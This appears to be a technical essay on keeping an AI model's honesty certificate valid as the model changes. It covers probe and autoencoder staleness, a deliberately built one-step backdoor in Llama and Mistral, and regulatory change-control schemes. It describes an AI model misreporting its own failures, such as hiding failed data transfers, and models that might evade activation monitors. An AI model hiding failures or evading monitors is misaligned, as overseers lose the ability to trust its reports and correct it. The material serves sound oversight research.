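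To test this on real updates, Bakker and Louizos trained probes on XSTest for two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They then quantized the models or fine-tuned them on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table shows the range of average AUROC losses, in points. By Duan's definition, a five-point drop is large.

| Model and update | Standard probe, one layer | Anchored probe, one layer | Anchored probe, six layers |
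| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, quantized | 2.3–3.6 | 2.3–2.6 | 0.3 |
| 7B, quantized | 0.2–0.3 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.1 or less |
| 3B, refusal training | 8.0–9.8 | 4.0–7.4 | 3.3–4.2 |
| 7B, refusal training | 4.8–8.1 | 6.5–13.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

The six-layer anchored probes clearly held up best, but the toy example doesn't explain why. For these results, Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the old model. Recomputing them after the update should have helped if the anchors and the test prompts had moved together. It often helped the one-layer probes, but it made little difference to the six-layer probes in some settings and hurt them in others. In one setting on the 3B model, recomputing increased the six-layer probes' loss from 3.3 to 5.8 points.

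Much of the benefit may come from combining layers, since one-layer anchored probes did worse than standard ones after most of the refusal training on the 7B model. Each standard probe read only one layer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the anchors and the extra layers. M's developer could separate them by also training a standard probe on all six layers.

Developers can also use an anchored probe on an unrelated replacement model after running that model on the anchors, because the list of angles has the same length for every model. On two sets of safety data, anchored probes trained to predict whether a model's own answer was unsafe had AUROCs of 94.9 and 87.5 on the model they were trained on, and 86.4 and 83.6 when transferred to a different model. Standard probes transferred between two models of the same size did no better than chance on trivia questions.

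The transfer can also fail completely. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem scored only 52.4 on GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 78.7, so the information was present but the old probes didn't detect it. A developer without labelled cases from the new model would have had no way to know that the old probes had failed.

### From a base model to its successors

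*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that heavier training does not always do more damage, although Duan's results might suggest that it does. The study trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat version and a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the reasoning models by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 samples prepared with its stronger R1 model.

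The study measured how far the representation of harmfulness had moved by comparing the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one in each model. This direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another benchmark.

After a rotation of this size, a probe still keeps most of the separation between the two classes. If rotation were the only change and the classes formed round clusters, a probe at an angle θ to the new direction would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30°. For the distilled models, this formula gives 82% to 86%, and the probes kept 88% to 98%.

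One possible reason is that a probe responds only to movement along its weights. The toy probe gives the middle entry no weight, so an activation that moves from (3, 4, 1) to (3, 9, 1) still scores 5. Directions unrelated to safety also rotated by similar amounts. The angle is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

Although the AUC barely changed, the old thresholds became less reliable. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged roughly a third of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models and between 38% and 68% on the distilled ones.

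Comparing the tasks makes these results easier to reconcile with Duan's. The successor study used XSTest, as did Duan's refusal monitor, the most stable of the four. The study also picked the most promising layer for each model and averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan included six fixed layers and used only the final token. A frozen probe for personal information might have done much worse on the same distilled models.

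Probes aren't always stable on XSTest, though. Bakker and Louizos used it too, and their standard probes lost 5 to 10 points after the model was trained on a few hundred refusal examples. One of their models was Qwen2.5-7B, which Duan also tested. They report averages over layers, which a few bad layers can pull down, whereas Duan's small loss is a median. Their refusal training also used different data. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most, but the amount of training doesn't predict staleness on its own, since a few hundred examples harmed some probes more than 800,000 harmed others.

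### Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders

Replacing a probe takes little computing, but replacing a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can take days, so it matters more whether an old autoencoder still works. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, a 2024 forum post, reports that SAEs trained on a base model work surprisingly well on its chat version. The usual test replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that on Mistral-7B, the base SAE preserved 98.85% of this ability, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%.

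The exceptions were Gemma v1 2B, where the autoencoders did not transfer, and unusually large activations in the other models, where they failed. These activations made up less than 1% of the total but caused errors that spread through later computation.

A sparse autoencoder's features can also behave differently after an update even when its reconstruction is almost as good as before. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied the same autoencoder to a model before and after reinforcement learning. The share of variance that the autoencoder failed to explain rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%. But the overlap between the features active before and after training (those active in both, divided by those active in either) was 0.716, compared with 1 if the same features had stayed active.

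This could mean that the model had started computing different things, or that some features no longer stood for the same concepts. An auditor who relies on a feature labelled "deception" would need to recheck which texts activate it. Layers near the output need the most attention, since the largest feature change was more than four times as large at layer 27 as at layers 6 and 13.

The damage may be concentrated in a few of the autoencoder's features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning and found that the training mainly affected a small subset of features. A monitor that depends on that subset could fail even if the autoencoder as a whole still seems to work well, though monitors that use other features might be unaffected.

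Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but say they didn't study this carefully. They usually train a Claude model's autoencoder from an early version of the model, and the autoencoder also appears to work on the pretrained model and other versions derived from it.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. For each of four models, they applied an existing autoencoder to 20 light fine-tunes, each trained to conceal a different secret word. They measured the share of activation variance the autoencoder could reconstruct from its own explanations. After fine-tuning, this share rose slightly on Qwen2.5-7B and changed little on two Gemma models. On Llama 3.3 70B it fell by an average of 0.31 on prompts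 about the secret-word game, but by only 0.08 on neutral prompts. The autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

On all four models, prompts about the game moved the activations several times as far as neutral prompts did. An auditor who retests an instrument only on neutral text could therefore miss most of the damage. If an update trains M on database work, the retest should include reports on database tasks. The auditor should also check the explanations for false claims.

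Blasi Núñez and colleagues also used the old autoencoder to study what an update had changed. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same neutral prompt, then had the autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tunes before the model had written anything.

The method did less well on three models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Its reports averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80, and the best competing white-box method scored 3.55. M's developer could use such reports to decide where to look for new misbehaviour, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

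### Measure, realign, retrain, rebuild

None of these experiments closely matches M's situation. Duan's models were small, all twelve updates kept the same architecture, and none of the monitors was meant to detect deception. The experiments also didn't involve attempts to evade the probes, which a model might learn to make if its developer trained it against them. The evidence is therefore more useful for choosing a repair than for deciding to skip M's test.

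The developer should first run the updated M on known cases, label the reports it writes, and score them with the frozen probe at the old threshold. Reports saved from the old M aren't enough, because the updated model may misreport in different ways. As before, the probe has to detect at least 252 of 300 misreports to support a claim of 80% recall. Duan recommends retesting by default after any fine-tuning and making spot checks after quantization. If the misreports still score well above the honest reports and only the false-positive rate has changed, a new threshold may be enough. The developer can set it using honest reports, which are easy to collect.

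If the probe no longer separates the two groups, realignment is the next thing to try. Fitting the realignment matrix requires no labelled cases, so the developer can save all of M's few known misreports for the test, which still needs them. The developer then needs to reset the threshold, since the realigned scores may not fall in the same range as the old ones.

The developer next retrains the probe on a second set of labelled misreports that isn't used for testing. This produces a new probe, even if it has the same name and reads the same layer, so the developer has to repeat the earlier checks on what it measures.

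If a retrained probe also fails, the developer has to rebuild the monitor with a different layer, different examples or a different method. The signal may be somewhere else in the model, or it may no longer exist in a form that a linear probe can detect. The developer will probably also have to rebuild the monitor when a model with a different architecture replaces M, although some parts may be reusable. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used maps between activations to transfer sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes. Because sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train, they suggest training them on a small model and moving them to a larger one.

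After each attempt to repair the probe, the developer should test it on labelled cases that weren't used in earlier attempts. Repeated attempts give an inadequate probe more chances to pass by luck, so the developer should also record the failed repairs along with the one that worked. A pass shows that the probe works on the updated M, but it doesn't settle whether the certificate for the old M can be renewed.

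## Issuing, renewing and withdrawing the certificate

Suppose the developer fine-tunes M, the old probe fails, and realignment repairs it, so that it catches 255 of 300 new misreports. The detection claim on M's certificate is true again. But the certificate also records that reviewers found no misreporting in 20,000 tasks, all of which M did before the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned M might misreport one failure in 50, and nobody will know until someone runs the repaired probe on its new work.

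Renewing the finding therefore means repeating the search. The 20,000 tasks run automatically, but reviewers then have to read about 200 flagged reports. A developer can run fewer tasks and accept a weaker result. Finding no misreports in 5,000 tasks instead of 20,000 raises the upper limit on M's rate of misreporting from about 1 in 5,300 to about 1 in 1,300.

### Why earlier tests don't cover an updated model

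It would be cheaper to test M once and establish that ordinary updates won't make it misaligned. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that tests of a model's outputs can't establish this. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input x and an output y that the model should not give, such as a question about making a bomb and an answer with working instructions. A model f is statically aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. The developer then takes one training step on a dataset V,

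θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

where θ is the model's weights, L is the training loss and α is the size of the step. The model is robustly aligned for V if it still avoids every pair in O after this step, whatever the value of α. This is a minimal requirement, since fine-tuning usually takes many steps.

The theorem holds for any non-empty O and V, under mild technical conditions. Static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box test can establish robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. The proof uses the fact that two sets of weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to training. For example, two models might each multiply their input by one weight and then by another. Both take a training step of size 0.1 on an input of 1 with a target output of 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss.

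| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They write the network's last layer as a product W₂W₁, then replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is an invertible matrix. A and its inverse cancel, so every output stays the same, but A affects how the weights change in training. They show how to choose A so that one step on V makes the model give a particular forbidden output. If the hidden layer has h neurons, one step can produce up to h − 1 forbidden pairs, so larger networks can hide more of these pairs.

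The theorem covers only black-box tests, but a probe on a middle layer wouldn't detect this construction either. The change affects only the end of the network, so all the earlier activations are the same.

The researchers also built language models with this flaw. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well at first, but badly after one more training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The table shows the altered Llama before and after a single training step on different harmless data.

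| Data used for the step | Safe answers to harmful requests | Correct trivia answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.4% | 54.9% |
| The same Alpaca examples | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 22.3% | 52.6% |
| GSM8K, a set of maths problems | 92.3% | 54.9% |

An unaltered Llama barely changed in any of these tests. The altered model would have passed a retest after the maths update and failed one after the Alpaca update, so passing after one update doesn't show that a model will pass after the next.

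Bakman and colleagues created the flaw deliberately and don't claim that it is common in ordinary training. One of the team, in the post *LLM Misalignment Can Be One Gradient Step Away*, calls this unlikely but notes that milder damage from harmless fine-tuning is well documented. The theorem is therefore a reason not to make promises about future versions of M, but it isn't a reason to expect sudden failures.

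Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the model's behaviour after the update. M's developer can already examine that behaviour by updating a copy of M and testing it before release. The post also suggests relying on external safeguards, because they would keep working however often the model changed. A filter that reads only text might keep working, but an activation monitor can become less accurate when the model changes.

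### Tying the certificate to exact weights

A certificate that covers only one set of weights has to identify them, and a hash of the main weights file isn't always enough. A developer can run M with a separate LoRA adapter, which leaves the main file and its hash unchanged but can still make a probe stale, as Duan found. The certificate should therefore list hashes for the probe, its threshold, and every file that affects M's computation, including adapters.

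A customer who receives a report from M also can't tell from a hash which weights produced it. A prototype that Anthropic set out in April 2026 to build by September 30 could help, because it is meant to trace outputs to specific weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that, while developing the prototype, the company began signing all the text its models process internally, and that the signing has caught one very rare, harmless fault.

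Anthropic first called the technique "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance. If outsiders could check the signatures, M's customers could match each report to the certificate. But a signature that identifies the weights wouldn't show which instructions or tools M had.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

The same weights can behave differently in a new setting, and the probe can fail there too. The examples in the table are invented.

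| What changes | How it could affect M | How it could affect the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | An instruction to sound confident leads M to play down failures | Scores shift on every task, so the old threshold no longer fits |
| Tools | A tool that deploys code creates new failures to hide | The logs look unlike anything in the training examples |
| Memory | M repeats a false report that it saved earlier | M now takes the report to be true, so the probe has no dishonesty to detect |
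| Users | Some customers complain whenever M reports a failure | The test set has no misreports made under this pressure |
| Inputs | Longer projects give M more chances to fail | Averaging over a long log hides a short signal |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other AI systems with bodies, warns that a claim about a deployed system can lapse without an obvious failure. The relevant changes it lists include changes to cloud services and newly discovered hazards, which M's developer may not control or even know about.

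### Deciding what to retest

Repeating every test after every change would be slow and expensive. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the components it depends on and how critical each one is. The response to a change then depends on the size of the change and how critical the changed component is.

| Size of the change | Critical component | Relevant component | Peripheral component |
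| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch | Review | None | None |
| Minor | Retest | Review | None |
| Major | Evidence becomes invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support an existing authorisation until a set deadline, but can't support giving the system more authority. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved, which Srivastava insists does not mean safe. If the register lists no dependencies for some evidence, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest.

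Srivastava hasn't tested the scheme and describes the table as illustrative. The scheme seems sensible for changes to tools and instructions, but judging changes to the weights by their size is risky. A developer could reasonably call a single training step on 32 examples a patch, because it is about as small as an update can be. A person would then only review the evidence, but such a step ruined the altered Llama. M's certifier should therefore treat any further training as a major change. Srivastava also acknowledges that the rules don't account for many small changes adding up, and suggests that organisations limit the total.

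A trigger based on capability would also miss some updates, because a fine-tuned version of M could become less honest without becoming more capable. The alignment goal that Anthropic retired in October called for audits of significantly more capable models and of internal models that posed notable new risks, though the company usually allowed temporary internal use before an audit was complete.

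A certificate also needs an expiry date, because some changes will go unnoticed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask a developer to state and justify how long its argument will stay valid. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers point out that some abilities that would undermine this argument, such as a model's awareness of its situation, also make the product more useful, so developers work to improve them. They want the developer to state in the safety case what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

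Brundage and colleagues propose checking each claim as often as its subject tends to change, and using software to monitor things like configuration and patterns of use continuously. Software could compare M's files, instructions and tools with the certificate every day. The developer could test the probe on new misreports every month and repeat the whole assessment every six months. These intervals are guesses, as are the default periods in Srivastava's scheme.

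### Checks while the model is in use

If M writes 5,000 honest reports a week, a 1% false-positive rate should produce about 50 flags. A week with 80 flags would be very unlikely by chance. A week with only 20 also needs investigating, because a probe that has stopped working may flag very little. Either count could result from a change in M, in the probe or in the work customers send, so reviewers should read a random sample of unflagged reports as well as the flagged ones.

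The number of flags is a poor guide to recall. To check recall, the developer could provoke 100 new misreports each month on tasks like those customers have recently sent, and investigate if the probe catches 78 or fewer. This would trigger an investigation about 4% of the time if recall were still 85%, and about 89% of the time if it had fallen to 73%.

If an AI judge labels these reports, the certificate should also name the judge's version. Otherwise a new judge could make M seem more or less honest when M hasn't changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the methods for separating changes in a judge from changes in the system it judges are recent and mostly described in preprints. It also cites a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 of them without validation by human experts.

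### Suspension and withdrawal

A certificate lapses when it expires or one of its conditions fails, but this doesn't mean that its claims were false. A certifier should suspend a certificate if a check gives a worrying result that nobody can yet explain, and withdraw it if a claim turns out to be false or the evidence was never sound.

One confirmed misreport doesn't necessarily contradict a claim that M misreports in fewer than 1 in 5,300 tasks. At exactly that rate, 50,000 tasks would contain about nine misreports on average, and a probe with 80% recall would catch seven or eight of them. The chance of it catching 13 or more would be below 5%, so the certificate could set 13 confirmed misreports as the threshold for withdrawal. A single misreport that caused serious harm could still justify a suspension.

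The certifier can also withdraw the certificate because of the developer's conduct. If the developer trained M against the probe or concealed failed tests, the certificate was unsound from the start, and the certifier should tell customers that M's earlier reports are in doubt too. If the developer added a tool without telling the certifier, only the reports M wrote after that change are in doubt.

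### Existing schemes for systems that change

A dynamic or "living" safety case is one that developers keep up to date as the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) links each claim to measurements called safety performance indicators, some with thresholds that trigger an alert. The developer compares each new version with the previous one and dates all the evidence. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which concerns autonomous systems, engineers respond to a change by reopening the affected parts of the argument. They rank these parts by importance and by the effort needed for new evidence, and record whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

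In a living case for M, the probe's recall would be an indicator for the detection claim. If recall fell below 80%, the developer would have to reopen that claim and the finding that depends on it. This would show which evidence needed replacing, but it wouldn't make evidence about M's honesty easier to get.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further by letting medical device manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, explains how they will be developed and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

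The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to FDA's December 2024 text, departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the agency can seize the device or seek an injunction. The manufacturer has to set pass marks in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) reports that if a modification doesn't meet them, the guidance recommends recording the failure and not implementing the change.

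Another rule helps to stop small declines from adding up. Some manufacturers get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version authorised before any changes under that plan. M's certifier could similarly compare every update with the version of M it first certified, as well as with the version it replaces.

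A change plan for M might allow quantization as long as the probe catches at least 252 of 300 misreports and reviewers find no misreporting in 5,000 new tasks. Medical tests are easier to check, because doctors can often establish whether a patient had the disease, whereas nobody has an equivalent way to establish whether a model has a hidden goal. A plan like this would therefore suit narrow claims about M's reports better than a claim about its goals.

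The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI and published a discussion paper in August (FDA, 2026), which MedTech Dive says does not represent new policy or guidance. Comments closed on October 19. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) highlights the FDA's suggestion that manufacturers may need to monitor both the general-purpose model underneath their product and their own version of it. The FDA also suggests re-benchmarking modified devices and asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. M's certifier has a similar question to answer about how to evaluate the probe.

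Under the EU's AI Act, a third party that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system becomes its provider and takes on legal responsibility for it. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains that the original provider must then, where relevant, tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system can fail. If M were part of a high-risk system, a customer who substantially modified that system by fine-tuning M would become its provider and couldn't rely on M's old certificate.

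The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to declare their systems' accuracy. Under a 2026 amendment, this duty applies from December 2027 at the earliest. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), both the Act and the American rules make some provision for changes planned in advance. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) adds that European guidance covers changes to AI software in medical devices, but regulators and developers still need a way to decide when a change is large enough to require new evidence.

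*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* interprets the declared accuracy of a retrained system as a property of the training recipe, because a test of one version doesn't describe the next. The same approach could help a developer who fine-tunes M for dozens of customers. If 29 independent runs of the same recipe all passed, the developer could be 95% confident that at most 10% of runs would fail. The 29 runs would have to use the same kinds of data as later customers' runs, since the altered Llama showed how much the data can matter.

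### One model through a year

The results in this example are invented. In January, the probe catches 258 of 300 misreports, and reviewers find no misreporting among the flagged reports from 20,000 tasks. The certifier issues a six-month certificate. M then goes through four changes.

| Change | What the developer retests | What carries over | What lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March: quantization | The probe on saved misreports, and M on 5,000 new tasks | The probe and its threshold, if it passes | The limit of 1 in 5,300 |
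| June: fine-tuning on database work | The probe on new misreports, and M on 20,000 new tasks | The pass marks and test procedure | The finding and the probe's error rates |
| September: a deployment tool and a memory | The probe and M on tasks that use them | The certificate for M without them | Nothing, but M with them has no certificate |
| December: replacement by a successor | Everything | The wording of the claim, the pass marks and some of the tasks | Nothing for M, but the successor has no certificate |

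In March, the developer quantizes M. The new file has a different hash, so the January certificate doesn't cover it. As a spot check, the developer runs the 300 saved misreports through the quantized M, and the probe catches 256. But M's behaviour could have changed even though the probe still works. Bakman and colleagues cite several attacks that have been shown to make a model misaligned only after quantization. So the developer runs 5,000 new tasks, and reviewers find no misreporting. The certifier issues a new certificate with a limit of 1 in 1,300. It still expires in July, because some of the evidence dates from January.

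In June, the developer fine-tunes M on a customer's database code, and the March certificate no longer applies. The old probe catches only 219 of 300 new misreports. After realignment, it catches 255 of another 300, which is enough to pass. The developer then runs 20,000 new tasks, half of them on databases. Reviewers confirm nine misreports, all from database tasks in which M hid a failed data transfer. At 80% recall, this suggests a rate of about 1 in 900 database tasks. The certifier refuses to renew the certificate because, although the realigned probe works, the old finding isn't true of the new M.

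The developer could ask for a certificate that excludes database work, since M passed on everything else. But the developer would be choosing the scope after seeing the results, so the certifier would want a new test on the narrower scope. Instead, the developer trains M on examples of honest reports about failed transfers, without using the probe. This changes M's weights, so the tests start again with new cases. The new version passes in July, and its six-month certificate records that an earlier version failed.

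In September, the developer gives M a memory of past tasks and a tool for deploying code to customers' servers. The weights haven't changed, so the hash still matches. When M uses the new features, the probe flags 4% of honest reports. Raising the threshold brings this down to 1%, but the probe then catches only 231 of 300 misreports. The certifier can't certify M with the new features, although nobody has shown that the features make M less honest.

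Customers who want a certified model can leave the features off while the developer retrains the probe and repeats the checks on what it measures. The audit also needs new scenarios, because the tool could trigger behaviour that never appeared in M's earlier work.

In December, the developer launches a successor with a different architecture under the same product name. M's certificate remains valid until January for customers who keep using M, but it doesn't cover the successor. The developer has to build a new probe, find or provoke misreports by the new model, and measure the audit's detection rate on deliberately misaligned versions of it. The developer can start with the tasks that led M to misreport, but the new model may misreport on different ones. Until this work is finished, the developer shouldn't advertise the product as certified.
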